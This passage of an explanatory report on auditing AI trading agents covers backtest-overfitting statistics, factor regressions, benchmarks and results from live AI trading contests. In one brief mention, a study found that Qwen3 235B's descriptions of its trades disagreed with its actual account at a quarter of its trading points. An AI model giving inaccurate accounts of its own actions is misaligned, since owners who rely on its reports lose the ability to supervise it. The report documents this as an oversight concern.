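| What the publisher could choose from | N | Threshold SR₀, annualized | DSR |
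|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration fixed in advance | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 12 configurations | 12 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 60 single runs, treated as independent | 60 | 2.3 | 0.37 |

The usual pass mark is 0.95, so the same backtest passes if it was the only one and fails if it was the best of 12. A smaller spread between trials also raises the DSR. If the 12 ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the DSR would be 0.88. A publisher who leaves the worst trials out of the log therefore raises the DSR by lowering both N and V.

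The DSR is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio was SR₀ would have shown a lower ratio than the selected trial did. The probability that an agent has skill also depends on how common skilled agents are, which the formula doesn't include. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, therefore overstates what the DSR measures by describing it as a selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill.

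Harvey (2013), in work with Yan Liu, proposed reducing the reported ratio by a "haircut". The method converts the ratio into a p-value, raises the p-value to allow for the number of tests, and converts the result back into a ratio. In the simplest version, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, a ratio of 2.0 from one year of data and 12 tests shrinks to 0.6.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

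The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) measures how often choosing the best past performer leads to a below-average choice afterwards. The calculation needs the returns of every trial over the same dates:

1. Divide the dates into 16 equal blocks.
2. Take 8 of the blocks as the selection sample and the other 8 as the test sample.
3. Find the trial with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection sample.
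4. Check whether it ranks in the lower half of all trials in the test sample.
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing 8 blocks out of 16. The PBO is the share of cases in which the winner ended up in the lower half.

If no trial has an edge, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) averages about 0.5. *Backtesting and Validation* cites a proposal to reject any search with a PBO above 0.05. A strategy chosen from a search with a low PBO can still lose money, because the measure uses only how the trials rank against each other. The PBO can't be calculated from average results, which are all that many studies publish, according to Xu and colleagues.

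### An agent that counts its own trials

An AI agent can test a hundred strategies before its owner sees one result, so the owner may not know N, the number tested. Gencay's system counts them automatically. A language model builds strategies from a fixed set of price-based signals, and every strategy has to go through one testing program, which logs it. The log includes the agent's failed strategies, but not anything the operator tried before turning the system on.

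In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, and the log contained 102 trials. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the design years, 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. The threshold SR₀ was 1.21, close to the 1.1 that luck alone would give for about a hundred independent trials over five years. The DSR was 0.86, below 0.95.

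Gencay then tested the strategy on 2022 to 2025. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it gained 4.7% in four years, while the equal-weight portfolio gained 40.8%. The PBO had been only 0.01 because the winner still ranked above the other trials, most of which lost money.

A search by Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, with a best ratio of 0.44, which fell to −0.33 in the later years. In a separate search across 39 exchange-traded funds, the PBO was 0.80 on the design years alone. Consistent with that high PBO, the winner's ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

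Gencay also repeated a smaller version of the main search five times. All five winners came from the same family of strategies and gained between 26% and 33% in the later years, but none passed the DSR test. Their Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 were about the same as the equal-weight portfolio's 0.60, and their profits are not five separate pieces of evidence because all five traded through the same four years. The test could still be too strict, because four years of data are too few to confirm a modest edge.

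A strategy that its designer fixes in advance faces almost no deflation, since N is 1, but it can still fail. Gencay ran a personal trading system for gold through the same tests. It gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when gold gained 257%.

None of these tests can detect leaked information. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design years, 51.5 in the later years and a DSR of 1.00. A strategy can also pass these tests without any skill at picking investments. Among the portfolios of exchange-traded funds, the only ones whose later Sharpe ratios were clearly above zero were an S&P 500 index fund and an equal mix of all 39 funds, neither of which made any trading decisions.

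## Separating skill from market exposure

An agent can earn a large and repeatable return by owning shares while the market rises, which an index fund does for almost no fee. Before crediting the agent with skill, an auditor has to work out what its market exposure alone would have earned. That takes a suitable benchmark, a regression and, if the trade log is available, a comparison with random trades.

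### What each benchmark tests

An agent can beat one benchmark and lose to another over the same months, because each answers a different question.

| Benchmark | Question | What beating it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, such as short-term government debt | Was the risk worth taking at all? | Shares usually beat cash over long periods, with or without an agent |
| Index fund, bought and held | Would the owner have done better with the simplest investment? | The agent may have taken more or less risk than the fund |
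| Equal-weight basket of the stocks the agent could buy | Did choosing among these stocks help? | The agent may have held more cash or riskier stocks than the basket |
| Simple trading rule | Did the language model improve on a few lines of code? | The rule may have been a poor one |

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models simulated accounts to trade ten stocks on Shanghai's technology board from March to June 2026. The models' returns ranged from −3.6% to +10.8%. GPT-5.1 never traded, so it returned exactly zero. That beat the SSE 50 index of large Shanghai companies by 1.9 percentage points but trailed an equal-weight basket of the ten stocks by 1.7 points. The basket is the better comparison because the agents could not buy most of the companies in the index.

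The most useful simple rule to compare an agent against resembles the agent's own strategy. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) compares agents that trade around earnings announcements with a rule that always buys before the announcement, and with a small statistical model that receives the agent's inputs as numbers. If an agent beats the rule but only matches the statistical model, the information was useful but the language model was unnecessary.

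*From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules* (2026) uses a similar control for Chinese stocks, a rule that weights several stock characteristics equally. After costs of 10 basis points per side, the language models returned an average of 6.3% to 11.2% a year, depending on the model and the index, while the rule returned 8.6% to 10.4%. Over 72 months, the models' average monthly returns differed from the rule's by −0.32 to +0.17 percentage points, so the language models had no consistent advantage.

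### The factor regression

A regression adjusts for how much risk the agent took. Li and colleagues use the simplest version, with the market as the only factor:

Agent's return − cash return = α + β × (market return − cash return) + ε

Each term covers one period, such as a day. The left side is what the agent earned above cash. Beta (β) is how far the agent's return typically moves when the market moves by one point. Alpha (α) is the average return left over after subtracting the part due to beta, and ε is the remaining noise, which averages zero. The estimates are:

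β = covariance of the two excess returns ÷ variance of the market's excess return

α = agent's average excess return − β × market's average excess return

Suppose a portfolio keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash that pays 0.3% a month, and rebalances monthly without anyone making decisions.

| | Index fund | Half-cash portfolio | Fund minus cash | Portfolio minus cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
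| Month 1 | −8.0% | −3.85% | −8.3 | −4.15 |
| Month 2 | +3.0% | +1.65% | +2.7 | +1.35 |
| Month 3 | −9.0% | −4.35% | −9.3 | −4.65 |
| Month 4 | +2.0% | +1.15% | +1.7 | +0.85 |
| Compounded | −12.0% | −5.4% | | |

The portfolio beat the market by 6.6 points, but every figure in the last column is exactly half the one beside it, so beta is 0.5 and alpha is zero. The same portfolio would have trailed the fund in a rising market.

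High exposure can make an agent look more skilled than it is in the same way. The agent in the first section's table of returns made 11.1% over four months, while its index fund made 8.1%. Its beta was 2.7 and its alpha was −1.9% a month. An investor who borrowed at the cash rate to hold 2.7 times their capital in the fund would have averaged 1.9 points a month more than the agent. Four months are far too few to estimate alpha or beta reliably, but the example shows how an agent can beat the market and have a negative alpha.

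Shares also move together in groups. If small companies outperform large ones for a year, an agent that happens to hold small companies will look skilled in a regression that includes only the market. Wang therefore uses four factors for the runs on rta-bench-1. The market factor is the S&P 500 fund's return minus the return on short-term government debt. Size is the return of small companies minus the S&P 500 fund's return, and growth is the Nasdaq 100's return minus the S&P 500 fund's return. Momentum is the return of the benchmark's recent winners minus that of its recent losers. The regression estimates a beta for each factor, and alpha is the return that remains after subtracting all four contributions.

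*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) repeats its calculation for one portfolio without the two positions that contributed most, which shows whether alpha depends on a couple of lucky picks. This check takes little work, as does checking what a beta covers. The paper's betas cover only invested money and leave out days in cash. That is a legitimate choice, but it gives a higher beta than the customer's whole account has, so a report should state which one it uses.

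### Ninety-one runs on US stocks

Wang applied the four-factor regression to 91 runs of six models on rta-bench-1. The table gives each model's average return in the runs that hid names and dates, with its market beta in brackets.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (0.35) | −3.7% (0.29) | +0.9% (0.30) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (0.70) | −8.4% (0.46) | +13.7% (0.47) |
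| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% (0.59) | −5.3% (0.58) | +16.9% (0.50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (0.59) | +0.4% (0.55) | +25.4% (0.34) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% (0.23) | +1.4% (0.01) | +7.4% (0.23) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (0.19) | −1.6% (0.25) | +10.6% (0.19) |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models beat the fund in 2022, much as the half-cash portfolio did. The agents held an average of only 44% of their money in stocks that year. They also held too little stock during the 2026 rally, when every model trailed the fund. Sonnet beat the fund in 2020 by leaning towards growth stocks, and its alpha that year was +3.6% with a t-statistic of 0.4.

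None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. The largest t-statistic in absolute value was 1.79, although four or five of 91 independent runs would be expected to exceed 2 by chance alone. A single run is too short to detect a modest alpha, so the average across runs is more informative. That average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. A typical alpha of even 1% a year is therefore unlikely for agents of this kind, at least in these three periods.

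To measure how much of each return came from exposure, Wang added up the absolute values of the factor contributions and alpha. The factors accounted for 78% of that total in the median run. Some of the contributions were losses, so 78% is not the share of profit that came from the market.

A negative alpha can come from bad timing as well as bad stock picking, because the regression fits a single beta to each run for the whole period. In 2020 the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, but 14% at the low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised this to 42%.

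The trend-following rule, which buys when a stock's recent average price rises above its longer-run average, earned more than every agent in both 2020 and 2026. It needs no forecast and no language model. But it was the best of the five textbook rules Wang tested. The other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, and four of the six models beat all of them. Picking the winning rule after the test makes the agents look worse than they are, so auditors should choose the rule beforehand. The stocks were chosen with hindsight, which also helped the rule in 2020.

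### Comparing trades with random choices

A year of trading produces one annual return but hundreds of trades, and an auditor can compare each trade with what a random choice would have earned. Suppose an agent buys a bank's shares on a Monday, and the shares beat the index fund by 1% over the next five trading days. The test replaces the bank with a random financial company from the same list, keeps the day and direction of the trade, and records that company's result. Doing this for every trade produces one random version of the run. Wang generated 1,000 random versions of each run and checked where the agent's actual average ranked among them. Agents without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average.

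The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile when compared with random stocks. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th; by chance, about 4.5 would fall at each end. The random stocks come from the same list as the runs' stocks, so the test removes the advantage of a list chosen with hindsight.

Wang ran a second version on whole portfolios, keeping each agent's daily weights but replacing each holding with a random stock. The agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile on average when the replacements came from the same sector and at the 55th when they came from any sector, so choosing sectors may have helped a little. Neither version can detect skill at deciding how much to invest, because the random portfolios invest the same amount as the agent.

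The agents' selling looks worse than their buying. Over 9,101 trades, the stocks they sold beat the index fund by 0.32% in the next five days (t-statistic 2.2). After twenty days, the stocks they had bought had beaten the fund by 1.01%, and the ones they had sold had beaten it by 0.94%.

### Removing and swapping the headlines

If an agent's skill lies in reading news, removing the news should lower its return. Wang tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all three periods, three times each. In one set of runs, the prompts had no headlines. In another, Wang replaced each stock's headlines with those of a different stock, rewritten to carry the original stock's alias, so the agent had the usual amount of news but about the wrong company.

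| Change | Effect on total return, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 | −3.4 to +2.7 |
| Another stock's headlines | −2.2 | −5.3 to +1.1 |

Both intervals include zero, but they are wide enough that correct headlines could still add a few points a year. The individual decisions give more precise evidence. They were slightly better on average in both sets of altered runs, but the difference could be due to chance.

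All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with high news scores, a measure of how positive recent headlines were. But the score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the following week's return. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had just had bad news, and nearly the same share, 31.2%, when the program hid that news from them, presumably because the price had already fallen.

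### Ten agents on Chinese stocks

KTD-Fin splits returns differently and includes larger models. Zhu and colleagues had ten models trade CSI 300 stocks from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, with names and dates masked. The agents could look up prices and statistics but not sell short, and their orders filled at the next day's open.

Instead of estimating each agent's average exposure over the whole period, the method starts from the stocks the agent held each day. For every trading day, a regression across all the stocks estimates:

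Stock's return = common return + sum of (style exposure × style's return) + stock's own return

The common return is what all stocks shared that day. Styles are nine traits, such as momentum and volatility, measured before the day begins. Suppose the common return is 0.5%, each unit of exposure to volatility adds 0.2%, and a stock with an exposure of 1.5 gains 1.3%. Volatility accounts for 0.3% of the gain, so the stock's own return is 1.3 − 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.5%. An agent with a tenth of its money in the stock earns 0.05% from selecting it that day.

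| Model | Total | Common | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +53.3 | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +48.6 | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +33.3 | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
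| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +18.6 | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +5.1 | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The figures are percentages averaged over repeated runs. Five of the ten agents had a median compounded return above the index's 36.9% gain. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection return, and its +0.2 points over more than two years is effectively zero. The other agents would have done better by holding average stocks of the same styles.

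Trading costs may explain part of the worst selection results. The bottom four agents traded 73 to 101 times their account value a year, while the other six traded 14 to 44 times theirs. At KTD-Fin's average charge of 10 basis points per side, the bottom four would have paid roughly 16 to 22 points over the period, much less than their selection losses.

Zhu and colleagues trained 18 simple statistical models for the same task on nine price-based measures from earlier years, and 14 beat the index. The best gained 86.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7.4%. The best language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3% but had a maximum drawdown of 24.5%. The language models tended to hold volatile stocks that had risen recently, while most of the statistical models tended to hold less volatile ones.

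### Positive results and newer models

Two live tests from 2026 found evidence of stock-picking skill. In *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?*, Fatouros and Metaxas (2026) evaluated MarketSenseAI, their own company's product. The system rates each stock monthly from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Over 19 months, an equal-weight portfolio of its strong buys among S&P 500 stocks gained 46.8%, while an equal-weight portfolio of all the stocks gained 21.6%. The strong-buy portfolio beat 99.7% of 10,000 random portfolios with the same number of stocks on the same dates.

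Leaked information is unlikely to explain the result because the ratings were made live, and the system traded only monthly, so ordinary trading costs would not remove an advantage of one percentage point a month. But the random portfolios were drawn from the whole list without matching sectors, and financial companies made up a larger share of the strong buys than of the list. The system also did well in the same test on S&P 100 stocks over 35 months, but its portfolio reached only the 83rd percentile, which is not statistically significant.

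For *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a model search the web every night and score about 1,000 large US stocks. From April 2025 to January 2026, the 20 highest-scoring stocks gained about 50%, against 26% for the Russell 1000 index. After adjusting for six factors, the draft gives a daily alpha of 0.184% in its text but 0.334% in its regression table, both statistically significant.

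The estimated market beta, about 0.3, is surprisingly low for a portfolio of only large US stocks. This may be because the portfolio's returns are measured from open to open, while standard published factors are measured from close to close. The mismatch would lower the estimated beta and count some of the market's gain as alpha. The portfolio beat the index by only about 0.1 percentage points a day, so an alpha near that figure is more believable. Trading costs would reduce it further. The portfolio replaced 57% of its stocks each day, which would cost about 0.06 percentage points a day at 5 basis points per side.

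These results are a good reason to keep testing, particularly since rta-bench-1 tested only long-only agents that decided once a week, could not search for information, and chose among 56 of the largest US companies. The prices of small companies react more slowly to news, so an agent might have more time to profit from it. Wang also let three models sell short, which raised returns by 9 points in 2022 and lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020. Alpha stayed negative in all but one setting.

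The six models were small or mid-size, and none is among the strongest available in December 2026. KTD-Fin's larger models did no better at picking stocks, but newer models have since replaced them too. *ForecastGym* (2026) tests some newer mid-size models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on contracts that pay out based on future events. The models forecast without seeing the market price, and a fixed rule traded on their forecasts. All four models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar staked when the rule sold at the next checkpoint. They lost 4 to 6 cents when it held each contract to the end, though the intervals for those results include sizeable gains. Most of these contracts have little to do with the stock market, so their profits need much less adjustment for market exposure.

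### Usefulness without alpha

An agent with no alpha may still be worth having if it carries out a plan reliably, limits losses or saves its owner time. Ang and colleagues describe this kind of role for their asset-allocation agents, which do the analysis under human oversight. The agents must follow an investment policy statement, the same document that sets limits for human managers.

There is good evidence that trading agents follow rules in their prompts. Wang added one instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, to keep at least 30% of the account in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risk-off. The share of the account in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Two other prompts required a fixed amount of cash at all times.

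| Instruction | Share in stocks | Largest drawdown | Return | 95% interval for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 | −19.4 to +4.5 |
| 30% cash always | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 | −18.7 to +7.6 |
| 50% cash always | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 | −19.5 to +16.8 |

The rules limited losses, but moving money from the agent's account to a savings account would also do that. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the fixed floors raised returns by 12 and 24 percentage points in 2022 and lowered them by 21 and 25 points in 2020.

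An agent meant to limit losses should be compared with a passive portfolio that has the same average share in stocks. If the agent averages 40% in stocks, that portfolio holds 40% in an index fund and the rest in cash. The agent limits losses only if its drawdown is smaller than the portfolio's, and the report should state how much return it gave up to achieve this. Rule-following should be measured separately, as the share of the agent's decisions that complied with its rules.

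The value of saved labour is the number of hours the owner saves multiplied by an hourly rate, minus the cost of the model. Suppose an owner used to spend 48 hours a year carrying out a plan and now spends 42 approving an agent's orders, as in the earlier example of supervision. At $50 an hour, the owner saves $300 before paying for the model. The more expensive model priced earlier would cost $179 a year at one decision a day, leaving $121. If the owner instead reviewed the agent for ten minutes once a month, the net saving would be about $2,120.

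Less supervision makes sense only if the agent's reports are accurate. Liu and colleagues compared agents' reports with their accounts and found that Qwen3 235B's descriptions of its trades disagreed with the account at 25% of the points where it traded. An owner would still have to check the broker's statement, and that time belongs in the calculation.

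## What live contests and deployed agents have earned

Most of the stock-picking tests in the previous section replayed old prices. Since 2025, several groups have had language models trade at current prices, so the outcomes can't be in the models' training data, and a few groups have used real money. Most of these agents lost money, though in nearly every contest at least one made a profit.

### Alpha Arena's first season

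Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena from 18 October to 3 November 2025. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and ether, on the exchange Hyperliquid. The money and the fees were real. Two news outlets published the results, ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*:

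| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Return | Final balance, Protos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | $3,733 |
| All six | $42,298 | −29.5% | $43,171 |

The outlets agree on the two winners but differ by up to $1,261 on the losers, and they rank Grok and Gemini in opposite order. ForkLog took its figures from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's own website showed worse results. The two sets of figures may reflect open positions valued at different times. An auditor could resolve the discrepancy using Hyperliquid's public trade records.

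In the contest described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a program sent each model the same prompt every two to three minutes, with recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. The models got no news. Each reply specified a coin, direction, quantity and leverage, plus prices at which to take profits and stop losses. Nobody intervened in the trading.

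Nof1 illustrates the process with one profitable trade. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 Bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. Its stop was at $106,361, so it was risking about a tenth of the account. Over the next 16 hours the program queried Claude 443 times, and Claude held the position until the price reached its target of $111,000. The trade made about $1,840 before fees. Just before the sale, Claude's three positions together came to 7.4 times its capital, so a 1% fall in all three coins would have cost 7.4% of the account. The account was up 23% at that point, but it finished the contest well below its starting balance.

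Qwen, the winner, paid $1,654 in trading fees, according to Protos, which was 43% of what it would have earned without them. Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades and would have lost more than $3,000 even without fees. The published balances also leave out the cost of running the models. One call every two and a half minutes comes to nearly 10,000 calls per model. Decisions in the DX Research Group's later replay test cost 2 to 49 cents each, depending on the model. At those rates, the calls would have cost about $200 to $4,800 per model, compared with Qwen's profit of $2,232.

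The ranking depended heavily on the end date. On 27 October, nine days into the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Qwen then lost at least 39% from its peak and DeepSeek at least 48%.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested whether a gain like the one on 27 October needed any skill. He simulated random trading in the same six coins, with similar leverage and number of trades. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model had by that date. But that model was the best of six, and if six traders choose at random and independently, the chance that at least one does that well is about 47%.

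The season also had no passive benchmark. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, points out that without a Bitcoin benchmark, the results describe only how the models did in one particular market. An account left in cash would have beaten four of the six models. Nof1 listed the short period, the small sample and the influence of its prompt among the season's flaws, and warned that early successes might be luck.

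### Season 1.5 and eleven other arenas

The next contest, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 with eight models and $320,000 (ForkLog, *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*). Each model ran four $10,000 accounts at once, under different rules. In one it had no extra restrictions, in one it had to use strict stops, in one it could see its rivals' balances and rankings, and in one it could use the highest leverage. The models traded tokens that track the share prices of Tesla, Nvidia and other US technology companies, and these can be harder to trade than the shares themselves.

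The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only the six mentioned earlier made a profit. The best was a Grok 4.20 account that could see its rivals' rankings, which gained 34.59%. Grok gained 12.11% across its four accounts, according to 新浪网. If that figure is the return on the combined $40,000, the other three gained an average of 4.6%. One account is too little evidence to show whether seeing the rankings helped. Grok made 158 trades in that account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

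The previous season's ranking did not predict this season's well. An earlier version of Grok had lost about half its money in October. But the model version, the assets and the rules had all changed, so Grok's better result this season is weak evidence that it improved.

Azhang says language models are good at research but lost money in the contest because they trade too often, mistime their trades and choose the wrong size. He told ThinkAdvisor that they need elaborate supporting software to have any chance of making money. Nof1 plans to sell such software to individual traders, so it has an interest in that conclusion, although its results are consistent with it. The company raised $15 million in May 2026. Its second season, which had not started by late November, is meant to test Nof1's own models. Nof1 also plans longer trials that include buy-and-hold and simple momentum rules for comparison,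 which would fix two of the first season's worst gaps.

Contests run by others have produced similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas in which AI models trade. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. A report that an AI made money in a contest can therefore be true even if the typical entrant lost money. The results are not independent, because the arenas often use the same few models and may overlap in time. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks most of the arenas are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. He also expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with proprietary research and better execution.

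### Four benchmarks at live prices

Researchers have built their own live tests, usually with simulated money. DeepFund was one of the first. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) later introduced Agent Market Arena, and *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models. HKU Business School released the first results of its Agentic Trader in July 2026.

| Benchmark | Money | Costs charged | Length | What the agents traded |
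|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | Simulated | None mentioned by Qian and colleagues | 24 days | Five US stocks |
| Agent Market Arena | Simulated | None | Two months | Two stocks, Bitcoin and ether |
| LiveTradeBench | Simulated | None in its formulas | 50 days | 15 US stocks; ten Polymarket contracts |
| Agentic Trader | Described as "live trading", without saying whether the $100,000 per model was real | Not stated in the release | Six weeks | Currencies, a stock index and precious metals |

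Qian and colleagues criticise DeepFund as too small, because an agent that decides once a day for 24 days makes only 24 decisions per stock. They also report that DeepFund's results were similar whichever model it used, and conclude that the results reflect its fixed framework more than the models.

### Whether Agent Market Arena shows profitable trading

Agent Market Arena tested four agent frameworks, each with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every day from 1 August to 30 September 2025, each agent chose whether to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and ether. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents can "trade profitably in real time" and "consistently outperform" buying and holding.

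Their own results do not support the second claim. The table shows each framework's return when it followed the majority vote of its five models. The last column averages the returns on the four assets, which is what an investor would have earned by putting a quarter of the money into each.

| | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | +46.9% | −6.9% | +0.7% | +18.6% | +14.8% |
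| InvestorAgent | +29.1% | −5.5% | −2.2% | −2.0% | +4.9% |
| TradeAgent | −0.4% | +1.2% | −7.3% | −9.9% | −4.1% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | +23.7% | −9.1% | +39.7% | +6.3% |
| DeepFundAgent | +8.6% | +9.5% | −0.5% | +4.9% | +5.6% |

No agent beat buying and holding Tesla. The best of the 20 pairings of framework and model, InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1, averaged 10.7%, about four percentage points less than holding all four assets. None of these returns includes trading costs.

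Qian and colleagues emphasise that this pairing had a higher Sharpe ratio on Tesla than the shares themselves, 6.47 against 6.00. The difference is negligible, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over two months is about 2.4. The drawdown was also smaller, 4.4% against 6.3%, but that is usual for an agent that spends some days out of the market.

The return formula may have been unfair to the agents. It multiplies each day's price change by 1 if the agent buys, by −1 if it sells and by 0 if it holds. The paper describes holding as keeping the current position, but under the formula, an agent that buys Tesla on Monday and holds on Tuesday earns nothing on Tuesday. In a month when Tesla rose steadily, this would have penalised agents that bought and then held.

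The study also concludes that the framework matters more than the model. On each asset, HedgeFundAgent earned the same return with all five models, to two decimal places. Five different models are unlikely to choose identical trades for two months, so the fixed parts of that framework probably made the decisions. Its results show that a framework can outweigh the model, but they provide little evidence of how well language models trade.

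Jimin Huang, a co-author of the study, was more cautious in an interview for AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*, saying that no current system could show consistent improvement over even a simple buy-and-hold strategy. Huang's assessment summarizes the two months better than the paper's conclusion does.

### General ability and trading results

In LiveTradeBench, each model decides what percentage of its portfolio to hold in each asset, and the program rebalances to match at no cost. Yu, Li and You justify this by arguing that the trades are too small to move prices. That is reasonable for Nvidia shares but weaker for Polymarket, where the ten-contract order in *AlphaOpsBench* cost up to three times the best price. Free rebalancing also favours models that change their allocations often.

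The main finding of a trial of 21 models over 50 trading days was that those with high scores on LMArena, a general leaderboard based on users' preferences, did not necessarily trade better. HKU Business School reports something similar for its own reasoning tests. Short trials would produce these results even if better models were better traders, because luck would hide the difference. Suppose that models' true annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate perfectly with general ability. Fifty trading days give a standard error of about 2.2, so if the errors were independent, the correlation between ability and measured results would be only about 0.22. With 21 models, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero. The results are therefore not evidence that trading needs an ability these tests do not measure.

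The gap between winners and losers in Agentic Trader could also be due to chance. Ten models began with $100,000 each in April 2026. After six weeks, the best, Alibaba's Qwen, was up 9.9% and the worst, DeepSeek, was down 15.1%, a gap of 25 percentage points. Ten traders with no skill would produce a gap that large on average if their six-week returns had a standard deviation of 8.1%, which is an annual volatility of about 24%. That volatility would not be unusual for agents trading with leverage.

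The release is also inconsistent about the winner: its main findings list Qwen, but a later passage gives Kimi K2.5 the strongest return. Its observations about trading behaviour are more useful. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude were among the models with substantial losses. Qwen and Kimi made between 500 and 800. Grok made only about 200, so the number of trades alone does not explain the ranking.

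### 3,505 accounts with real money

The DX Research Group has published much larger records of two agent fleets that it built and ran. The first, DX Terminal Pro, ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and an agent running on the same Qwen model traded each account. The agents could buy only 12 memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on popularity. From time to time the rules eliminated the weakest token, and each purchase or sale cost the 2.3% described earlier.

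Barton and colleagues report that users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. The median account did much worse, ending at 0.492 times its stake, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

Both figures can be right because the first is based on total ether and the second on individual accounts. If one user deposits 90 ether and withdraws all of it, while nine others each deposit 1 ether and get back 0.49, the group withdraws 95% of its deposits but the median account loses about half. Users could also withdraw ether that their agents had never invested, so the 92% may include money that was never at risk. The median is more useful to someone deciding whether to open an ordinary account.

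The 3,505 accounts provide fewer than 3,505 independent tests of whether agents can trade, because they shared one model, three weeks and a dozen tokens, and often acted together. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. Their portfolios also grew more alike during the contest. A bad three weeks for memecoins would have hurt almost every account, however well the agents traded.

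Owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the typical owner. Of the 87 who set the sliders and never used the chat, 41% made a profit, the highest share of any group. Owners chose their own methods, so they may also have differed in how much they invested or how carefully they watched. The researchers found these patterns after the contest, and a new trial with randomly assigned settings would be a better test.

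### The second fleet and human traders

The second fleet opened in June 2026 on Hyperliquid, with 500 to 599 user-created agents. Most had paper accounts of $10,000, though a few trades used real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. By the group's own count in July, no user was ahead overall.

Barton and colleagues compared the agents with 1,961 human traders whose accounts held between $1,000 and $100,000. The first, third and fourth rows cover the four days to 15 August, and the second covers the surrounding week.

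| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts ahead for the week | 15% | 53% |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Positions that bet on a rising price | About 78% | About 60% |

This fleet had lost $217,000 by late July, as calculated earlier at a common fee, although a trader who wins 41% of the time can make money if the gains are large enough relative to the losses. Its paper accounts also paid no funding or slippage, while the human traders paid the costs of a real exchange.

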